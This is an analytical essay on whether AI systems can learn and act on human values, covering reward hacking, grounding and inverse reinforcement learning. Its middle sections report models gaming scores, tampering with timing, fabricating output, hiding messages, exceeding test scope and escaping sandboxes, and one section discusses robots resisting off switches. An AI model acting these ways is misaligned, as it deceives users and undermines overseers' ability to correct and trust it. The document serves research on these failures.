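In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He accepted that they had never predicted that machines would fail to understand human values. His argument was about a task between understanding values and caring about them, which is to build something that can tell a programmer how good an outcome is, judging about as well as an ordinary person. A machine could understand values and still fail to do this, by lying or staying silent. But when someone describes an outcome to GPT-4, it usually gives a sensible judgment that anyone can read.

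Barnett argued that MIRI had portrayed this task as hard. One of his examples was Soares's talk about the enchanted broom, in which the first difficulty is that Mickey's objective omits most of what Mickey cares about. Barnett also thought human-level judgment was a fair standard, because an ordinary rescuer knows not to blow up the building with the mother inside.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into what the machine pursues, which is harder than getting it into what the machine can predict. He later added the 2024 note to his essay on wishes to make the same point.

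Soares didn't dispute that GPT-4 grasps many nuances of morality, but denied that its judgments came in a form anyone could safely hand to a superintelligent optimizer. He also doubted that one of the next models, if trained only on text from before 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, would invent the indirect schemes that researchers have since proposed. One such scheme has the machine work out what people would want if they knew more.

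Barnett granted that GPT-4 may not care about human values at all, that nobody has worked out how to make a machine pursue them, and that this may be the hard part. Bensinger granted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, before it could match people at science in general. But he didn't think that a tool for judging outcomes had ever been an important part of the problem. The two sides still disagree about how much such a tool is worth and about who said what before 2023.

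One reply compared using a model as the judge to writing a program that phones a random stranger and asks what is good. Such a program also takes very little code, but it wouldn't make a powerful machine safe. The model is a better judge than the stranger because it can check every step of a plan quickly, with all the relevant documents available. But a machine whose objective is to win the judge's approval will benefit from the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. A machine that submits 100 harmful plans has about a 10% chance of getting at least one approved. If it submits 5,000, the chance is over 99%.

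A machine that is trying to help will rarely submit a harmful plan, so the same judge would work well as a safety check on it. Barnett therefore seems right that GPT-4 removed a real obstacle, at least for systems that don't search very hard for loopholes. His opponents are right that this doesn't determine what the machine will try to do.

### Models that knew and did it anyway

Researchers can now test this on real systems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 and other models a range of programming and research tasks. In one task described in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 had to write a program that ran as fast as possible. Its program found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered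 "no" each time.

METR caught o3 exploiting the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. This was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could read the scoring code, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 did it in every run.

The ten answers of "no" show only that o3 could judge the plan when asked, just as most models can say that sand runs through a funnel. The model may not have considered the user's intention while writing the program.

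Another METR experiment makes that explanation less likely. METR added instructions to a task, such as to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs, including 14 of the 20 in which the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real-world consequences. In SaliTrap, by contrast, models that had noticed a trap and carried on anyway nearly always recovered once the prompt stated the problem outright. Reminders help a system that has failed to apply what it knows, but they hardly helped o3, so o3 more likely failed to act on what it knew.

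The evidence isn't conclusive, because the ten answers and the test of instructions seem to come from different tasks. On some tasks, o3 consistently claimed that its exploits were what the user wanted. METR also admits that the high-stakes prompt was so contrived that o3 could have seen through it.

METR knows of only one case of a person behaving like this on its tasks, although people earned more money for higher scores. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

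METR suspects that training is the cause. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, and METR's tasks probably look more like that training than like the training in which models learn to follow instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested part of this explanation. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user wouldn't want:

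- A model has to summarize several articles, but one of the task files is empty. The program that checks the work looks only at the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program and then made up a summary of the missing article.
- A sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale.
- An email assistant sees a message from the user's colleague recommending a better email assistant. The test is whether it hides this message more often than a similar one about another kind of software.

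Two of the other settings involve programming, two use multiple-choice questions, and one concerns customer ratings. Every leading model tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then compared four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of exploits rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would turn a rate of 10% into 27%. The rate rose by an average of 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. This fits METR's explanation, since developers had trained all these models on mathematics and programming problems.

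Part of the increase must come from greater ability, though. The earlier models often got stuck in the more complicated settings, and a model that can't do the task usually can't cheat at it either. The figures therefore overstate, by an unknown amount, how much the training changed the models' inclination to cheat.

In a separate comparison, all six models exploited the settings more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. More reasoning can help a model notice a fact it overlooked, but these models could also use it to find the exploit.

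Forbidding the specific exploit worked better. It brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but had much less effect in programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that users rarely know in advance which exploit to forbid.

Controlled comparisons like these are still scarce for the models of late 2026. The closest thing to a rate comes from a security exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The testers had also switched off the security safeguards that protect Anthropic's released models, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

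METR has also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without people's knowledge. This is a judgment about what could happen, and the report does not estimate how often it would.

### Could it be misunderstanding?

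Some of these cases may have a more innocent explanation. In the two programming settings, one test requires a wrong answer, and a model counts as cheating if its program passes that test too. A programmer told to pass all the tests might do the same in good faith. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that their settings may be ambiguous, but reply that at least one model had a low rate of cheating in most settings, so the intended behavior can't have been too hard to work out.

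Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found that misunderstanding can even make a model look safe. They converted a set of small grid games into text. Some of the games have a visible score and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. In one game, a certain square can shut the agent down, and the hidden score rewards agents that don't resist. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the square for an object to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it had picked the object up.

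In another game, a boat is supposed to go around a track. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares and repeatedly collected the points for one of them. The prompts described the grid and the possible moves but not the aim of the game, so Çağatan and Zhao tested whether that omission explained the poor results. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, but the Thinking version had scored 48 without being told. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that missing information isn't the main problem.

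Their figures suggest that missing information mattered a lot, since stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models. Before that, the Instruct model had a terrible visible score of −20. A system that games its score should score well, so the model was probably just bad at the game. In a third game, every model took a shortcut that the hidden score penalizes, but the prompt included no rule against it. Like the missing rules in AM-Bench, this shows what happens when nobody tells the agent about a rule.

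Misunderstanding could also explain more serious events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that believed its instructions would have thought it was harming nobody.

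Anthropic nevertheless judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already blamed a failure of operational security, as well as the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Motivated reasoning makes it hard to separate understanding from conduct. A driver late for a flight may sincerely believe that the traffic light was still yellow, but would have seen it correctly if they weren't in a hurry. If something similar happened in these models, they did misunderstand their situation, but partly because the truth would have stopped them from finishing the task. Giving such a system more evidence may not help much, since it already had evidence and discounted it.

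Anthropic was judging its own models, which is a reason for caution, although it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. It also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity to do this kind of damage. The problem isn't limited to one company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had just disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

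The testers in the British exercise had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a configuration error can't explain what it did. Newer models behaved better in the exercise, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, the improvement may not carry over to real work. A model that believes it is in a test could be careful because it suspects that someone is judging its behavior, or careless because it thinks that the people and computers involved are imaginary.

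### Can intelligence and goals be separated?

Bensinger's reply to Loosemore assumes what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Mitchell objects to this thesis in her column for Quanta Magazine, arguing that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone can insert a goal. People's intelligence is closely connected with their goals and values, their sense of self and the society around them. She thinks it much more likely that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals as people do, through a social and cultural upbringing.

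Like Loosemore, Mitchell finds it strange to imagine a machine that surpasses people at everything and still lacks common sense. Loosemore expected such a machine to notice its faults and repair itself, but Mitchell doubts that anyone could build it.

The evidence from language models partly supports her. A model picks up its habits from human writing, ratings and rewards in the same training that gives it its abilities, so developers don't insert a goal into a finished intelligence. The experiments with pairs of models fit this too, since reinforcement learning for reasoning changed both what the models could do and how they behaved.

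It changed their behavior for the worse. The rate of exploits did not fall as the models got better at reasoning, as it should have if greater intelligence brought humanlike goals with it. Systems that understand requests about equally well can also behave very differently. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 came out within a few months of each other in 2025, and they were near opposite ends of the ranking for exploits.

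Mitchell could answer that these models aren't generally intelligent in her sense. That may be true, but then her objection is no reason to feel reassured about the systems people use now. It also doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible in principle. Even if intelligence and goals are closely connected in people and usually develop together in machines, that wouldn't make every other combination impossible. Her account is more useful as a prediction that a model's goals will depend on its training, which for today's reasoning models includes a great many mathematics and programming problems where only the score counts.

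## Does understanding people require a body or contact with the world?

Mitchell thinks a machine would have to acquire its goals through something like a human upbringing. An older and stronger claim is that a machine can't understand people unless it has a body like theirs, or at least some contact with the things they talk about. On this view, a machine that has never burned its fingers doesn't really know why nobody wants to be handed a hot dish.

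The claim conflates bodily experience with a link between words and things, both of which are called grounding. A system could have either without the other, so an argument for one isn't necessarily an argument for the other.

### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticizing AI research in the 1960s. In one of his examples, Janet plans to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, and a friend warns her that Jack already has one and will make her take it back. In a lecture at the University of Houston, Dreyfus (1998) pointed out that any four-year-old knows which kite would go back to the store. A programmer might give a computer the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but that rule has exceptions, which have exceptions themselves. People are happy to get more dollar bills, marbles or cookies, unless they already have too many marbles or the cookie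 is enormous.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, had suggested a reason for this ten years earlier in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They argued that common sense may be know-how, which they described as knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may learn how they typically behave and how to respond, without any theory of them. If common sense is know-how, there is no set of rules for programmers to find.

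Neural networks don't need such rules, but the brothers expected them to have a different problem. A network has to treat new cases like the old ones they resemble, and examples alone don't determine which cases are alike. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the steps grow by two. People usually agree on the reasonable continuation. The brothers thought that a network learning from its own experience would agree with us only if it shared our needs, desires and emotions, and had a humanlike body that could get hurt.

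Language models support the first half of this argument, because they can handle sentences like the one about the kite without anyone having written down the rules. The second half describes the car wash failure fairly well. Most models, unlike people, treated a 50-meter trip to the car wash as the same kind of case as a 50-meter trip to a coffee shop.

But if the failure came from lacking a body, it should persist in every model without one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the human raters on CORE-100, although it has no body. This suggests that a system can learn which cases people treat as alike without having the needs that make people do so, but a hundred scenarios with two options each are too small a sample of everyday life to refute the brothers. The brothers expected that a network taught by a designer to generalize correctly would fail outside the contexts the designer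 had in mind. They didn't consider training a network on a large share of everything people have written.

### A dictionary and an octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how the symbols in a program could mean something to the program itself. The words in a book have meaning only because readers supply it, and the same seems true of symbols that a program shuffles according to their shapes. This argument about words and things doesn't depend on needs or emotions.

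Harnad compares getting meaning from symbols alone to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more words to look up. An adult might eventually work it out, as cryptologists do with ancient languages, by relying on a first language and experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese this way as a first language could never get started. Harnad concludes that at least some symbols must be connected to something other than symbols.

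His solution uses two kinds of internal representation that come from the senses. One is a copy of what reaches the eye, which lets a system tell two horses apart. The other keeps only the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else the system might mistake for a horse, which lets it recognize a horse. Once the system has learned "horse" and "stripes" through the senses, it can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes. So Harnad requires direct contact with the world only for a basic stock of words, and a camera could provide it. He also suggested that neural networks could learn the features.

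Thirty years later, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains each pair (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. When someone says "Open the window!", the listener has to work out which window the speaker means and what the speaker wants done to it. On this definition, understanding a request is very close to inferring its purpose.

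Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. It doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so when A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give a useful answer.

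Bender and Koller argue that meaning connects language to something outside it, and that a system trained only on text has no way to learn this connection because it receives only the language. When they gave the emergency with the bear to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus thought experiment has held up poorly as a prediction of what language models would be able to produce. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that models already gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus had overheard only two people chatting, whereas a language model's training data includes building instructions and advice about bears. But a useful answer doesn't settle whether the system that produced it understood the question, since A could have found the same advice in a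 book.

The argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program's inputs or outputs. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks supplies much of what that model lacks. Human ratings similarly connect ordinary requests to what people wanted, though less reliably.

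### Meaning from other words

One reply to the octopus argument is that meaning doesn't depend on contact with the things words refer to. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that meaning comes mostly from a concept's role among other concepts. Its best example is the postage stamp. A country could make stamps out of clear glass, or print them larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Because people know about payment, letters and delivery, they recognize these as stamps without having considered them all in advance. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

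Piantadosi and Hill also deny that text contains too little information to recover these roles. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. People's concepts likewise produced the text that models learn from, so a model might be able to infer those concepts from it. Whether it has done so depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so examining its training data alone can't settle the question.

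They grant that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", because it doesn't know what one looks like, much as a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O lacks part of the meaning of "water". They also list things that models in 2022 lacked, including the ability to simulate how their actions would affect their surroundings and knowledge of "the goals and desires that drive how people use words". Lacking that knowledge is a large gap for a system that has to infer people's purposes.

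Relations among words may also not determine what the words refer to. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" everywhere in a model's training text. Nearly all the relations between words would stay the same, but the model's directions would send a driver the wrong way. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the objection more generally, arguing that many networks of concepts could be consistent and that something has to connect the right one to our world.

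### Contact through other people

In their own answer, they accept that reference is essential but deny that a system has to encounter things directly to refer to them. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they learned the term from others, who may have learned it the same way. A language model could also refer to things through terms it learned from people.

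They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

- referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about;
- sensorimotor grounding connects it to sights, sounds or movements stored in the same system;
- relational grounding connects it to other words;
- communicative grounding is the work speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing;
- epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts.

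Only the first solves the problem Harnad illustrated with a dictionary, where words are defined only by other words. Linking the word "dog" to a stored picture of a dog doesn't help unless something makes the picture about dogs.

The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, and a history of selection must have given it the function of doing so. Smoke meets only the first condition. It carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not a mistake. A cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to edges meets both conditions. Evolution kept such cells because they detect edges, so a response where there is no edge is a mistake.

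Text gives a model information about the world indirectly, because people wrote it after seeing, touching and hearing about things. Later training mainly determines which of the model's internal states are kept. When raters reward true answers, training keeps the states that help produce them, and a false answer then counts as a failure of those states.

This second step is less certain than the first. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so training may instead select states that carry information about raters' opinions. Code that has to run is probably a better example, because looking right isn't enough to make a program work, although o3's exploits show that a model can learn about the scoring instead. Still, information about what people believe and approve of is useful for inferring their purposes.

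Philosophers haven't agreed on an answer. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having internal states about the world probably isn't enough for understanding. In a blog post on their paper, they add that a model's internal content might not match human concepts at all. For example, a model's word "clutter" could refer to real objects on a desk but include the papers its owner was about to sign. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion is right, such a model would still lack the humanlike concepts Mitchell demands.

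### What text conveys about ordinary words

Part of this dispute can be tested. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales were not directly about the senses, such as whether a word represents something good or bad and how exciting it is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, such as smelling a flower. Five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or torso.

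The human ratings came from two older studies with 829 and 3,500 participants. The models received nearly the same instructions as the participants. For example, the prompt for the excitement scale asked how arousing "human beings think each word is", so the models could predict people's answers without claiming to feel anything.

Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

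| | Trained on images | Not directly sensory (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The match was closest on the scales that weren't directly sensory and weakest on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may have matched worst because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, the problem is reporting bias again, and more descriptions of movement could fix it.

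The comparison somewhat favors the models. One person's ratings include quirks and careless answers, while a model's ratings are probably closer to an average of many people's. A model can therefore match a person's ratings better than another person does without understanding the word any better. This makes the models' low scores on the senses and movement more convincing than their high scores elsewhere.

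Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on scales related to vision. The strength of a scale's relation to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement for that pair, and 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Xu and colleagues call this an association because the models in each pair also differ in ways their developers haven't disclosed.

By the measure used in the table, GPT-4's largest improvement was on taste. GPT-3.5 fell short of the agreement between people by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Training on images is an unlikely explanation, because people's ratings for taste have almost no correlation with their ratings for vision. GPT-4 was probably just a better model in many respects. Gemini did train on images, but it matched people on none of the sensory scales.

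All four models are now old, so the gaps may have closed. The pattern is still informative because the knowledge that text conveyed best is close to what a helper needs. Even GPT-3.5's ratings of whether things are good or bad correlated at 0.90 with people's. Studies of people born blind also suggest that concepts can be learned without direct sensory experience. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born blind represented color concepts much as sighted people do.

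However, a model can know that people generally like parties without knowing that this host wants everyone to go home. Some requests also depend on knowledge of bodies. "Put it where I can reach it" means a lower shelf if the speaker is short or has a bad shoulder, and perhaps the front of the shelf if the object is heavy. A model that knows little about how arms and backs work could understand every word and still choose the wrong place.

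### Learning from a camera and a robot arm

A more direct approach is to give a system some of the missing experience. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking life. The network learned to match images from the video with what adults were saying at the time.

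The model picked the picture that matched a word such as "ball" or "crib" from four options about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A much larger system trained on 400 million captioned pictures scored about 67%. So a small amount of one child's experience is enough to link some words to things, roughly as Harnad hoped, without any innate knowledge specific to language.

This is much less than the child learned. The network received still frames and transcribed speech. It couldn't reach for the ball, get hungry, or ask for something and see what happened. The test covered names for visible things, which leaves out words like "want" whose meaning can't be shown in a picture.

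Meta's V-JEPA 2, the video model that did little better than guessing on IntPhys 2, can also control a robot. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video in 2025, then trained a version of it on under 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, so that it learned how the arm's movements change a scene. To use it, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The model predicts what would follow from many possible sequences of movements, *a*, and chooses the one that minimizes

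distance(predicted scene after *a*, goal picture)

The arm makes the first movement, the model receives a new image, and the process repeats. In laboratories new to it, the robot successfully picked up and placed objects 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the object.

That is impressive for so little robot data, but the person has already decided what they want and expressed it as a picture. The distance is a formal objective like any other. A picture of a cup on a shelf doesn't show that the cup should arrive without spilling, and the distance can't penalize the robot for breaking something outside the frame.

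Coelho Mollo and Millière say that connecting a language model to a robot gives the model no new power to refer to things, because a separate system moves the robot. They are more interested in models such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these models on images and language together with records of the robot's posture and actions. Training therefore preserves some internal states because they help the robot bring about a particular result in the world.

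Yet much of what such robots seem to know about people comes from the language model. RT-2, a robot model that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, could choose an energy drink for someone who was tired. It had learned this from the text and images on which the underlying model had trained, not from being tired or watching tired people. In a 2025 demonstration of Gemini Robotics 1.5, a robot sorted waste according to local rules that it looked up on the web. Both examples show written knowledge helping a robot work out what to do. Different evidence would be needed to show that controlling a robot helps a model understand people.

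### Would experience help with purposes?

None of these experiments measured how much experience helps in inferring purposes, so the results are compatible with it helping a lot or not at all. Xu and colleagues compared ratings of words, Vong and colleagues tested whether a network could match words to pictures, and Meta measured whether a robot arm put an object in the right place.

A fair test would start with several copies of one language model. One copy would get extra training on video of people doing household tasks, another would learn to do the tasks with a robot, and a third would read written descriptions of the same videos. The third copy is needed because video might help only by supplying facts that text could also supply. Researchers could give all the copies paired requests like those in CORE-100, some depending on weight and reach and others on manners or feelings.

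If the copies with video or robot training were the only ones to improve, and they improved only on weight and reach, experience would be a useful source of physical knowledge. Xu and colleagues' results make this the most likely outcome. If those copies also got better at recognizing when a guest wants to be left alone, the case for a body would be much stronger. Even then, the test wouldn't address part of Dreyfus's claim, because a camera and a robot arm wouldn't give the model hunger or pain.

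People can infer needs they have never had. A man can work out why a pregnant passenger wants a seat, and a vet can often tell what a dog wants. This is weaker evidence against Dreyfus than it looks, because the man has been tired and the vet has been in pain, and both can reason from those experiences, much as Harnad's system builds "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". Nobody can test a person who has had no experience at all. Language models are the closest substitute, and their scores on unstated constraints have risen a great deal without such experience.

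Sharing people's needs might help a machine understand them, but it could also give the machine reasons to compete with them. For example, a hungry waiter understands why a guest wants the last dumpling, but may also want to eat it.

A helper does need contact with the situation it is in. It can't know from past experience whether a particular dinner guest has finished eating, so it has to look at the plate or ask. It can do either with a camera and a voice, even if it has never eaten a meal.

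## Can a system learn human values well enough to fill the gaps as people would?

A helper that sees half a slice of cake on a guest's plate still has to interpret it. The guest could be full, on a diet, or planning to finish it after telling a story. Since nobody can write down everything people want, researchers have tried to make machines learn it from people's behavior, their ratings of a machine's answers, their moral judgments, and written descriptions of good conduct.

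### Working backward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a person's behavior. Early versions assumed that people always choose the best action. Later ones allow for mistakes by assuming that

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost never choose wrongly. Suppose someone eats either cake or fruit every evening and values cake 1 unit more than fruit. They will eat cake on 73% of evenings if β is 1, and on 95% if β is 3. The machine reverses this calculation, estimating how much they like cake from how often they eat it.

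Mitchell doubted that this technique could teach a machine about kindness, and it has trouble even with a simple preference between cake and fruit. The logarithm of the odds of choosing cake equals β times the difference in value, so if someone chooses cake 73% of the time, we can infer only that the product is 1. The difference could be 1 with a β of 1, or 2 with a β of 0.5. It could also be −1 with a β of −1, which would mean the person prefers fruit but tends to pick the option they like less. Researchers normally rule this out by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people mostly do what they want. This is usually sensible, but it can be wrong for someone on a diet.

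Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. They describe a person by a reward *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behavior and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, *p*(*R*). They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching longer can't help. For any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward.

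Suppose a man eats cake every night. All the following explanations predict this equally well, but they call for different kinds of help.

| What he wants | How he chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Rationally | Buy more cake |
| To lose weight | With a weak will | Stop buying cake |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Nothing |
| Never to eat cake | By always doing the opposite of what he wants | Throw the cake away |

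Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Two minus signs therefore turn a believable account of the man into one in which he wants the reverse of everything, and the two accounts are about equally simple. The account in which he acts purely from habit is probably simpler than the believable one, which has to specify when his willpower fails and by how much. Real biases involve many such details. In one experiment they cite, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

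They argue but do not prove that the believable account is more complex, and they acknowledge that its complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it. Someone could invent a language in which the believable account is very short, but only by already knowing which account is right. The argument from the two minus signs is harder to avoid.

Yet people make these judgments all the time. If the man hides the cake behind the lentils, asks his wife to stop buying it, and looks miserable after eating it, almost everyone will conclude that he is weak-willed. Hiding the cake and complaining about it are just more behavior, and he might enjoy doing both. People dismiss that possibility because they know others hide things to avoid temptation and usually mean it when they express regret. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs "normative assumptions" and argue that people must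 share them because they often agree about who is being irrational. These assumptions are a large part of common sense, and they play the same role here as the prior does when Bayes' rule is used to interpret a request.

A language model has learned from many stories about diets and broken resolutions, so it would probably interpret the man much as his neighbors do. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a developer who relies on the model's interpretation has assumed that people are usually right about one another, which is a normative assumption. The assumption seems good, but the model would also pass on people's common mistakes, such as taking a stranger's poverty for laziness. The assumption also leaves open whose interpretation to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

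### Staying unsure about the goal

A machine can remain uncertain about what a person wants instead of settling on one interpretation. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. A robot that copied the reward of an owner who likes coffee might try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, its goal is always to help the owner get what they want, and it has to find out what that is.

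When a robot learns what a person values by watching them, the person has a reason to teach it. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that they prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. People do something similar when they choose their words to suit the listener, and a machine that assumes they are only doing the task will misread them when they are teaching.

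An uncertain robot also has a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. Suppose a robot is about to throw out a pile of old newspapers and thinks there is a 90% chance that this is worth 10 to the owner, and a 10% chance that the owner is saving them and would lose 40. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average. If the robot waits, an owner who always chooses correctly will switch it off when the plan is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

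Owners make mistakes, though. If the owner makes the right choice with probability *q*, waiting is worth 9*q* − 4(1 − *q*), so *q* has to be above 69% for waiting to be better than acting. If the robot thinks there is only a 1% chance that the owner wants the newspapers, *q* has to be above 96%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

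The robot's reason to wait therefore shrinks as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, a robot that is certain of their wishes will not reliably leave its off switch alone. That is worrying because language models tend to be overconfident. Assistance games give a machine a good reason to defer to people only if it can estimate fairly accurately how likely it is to be wrong.

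### Helping to build a house

For years, researchers had tried assistance games only on tiny problems, mostly with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the video game Minecraft. A player builds a house, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

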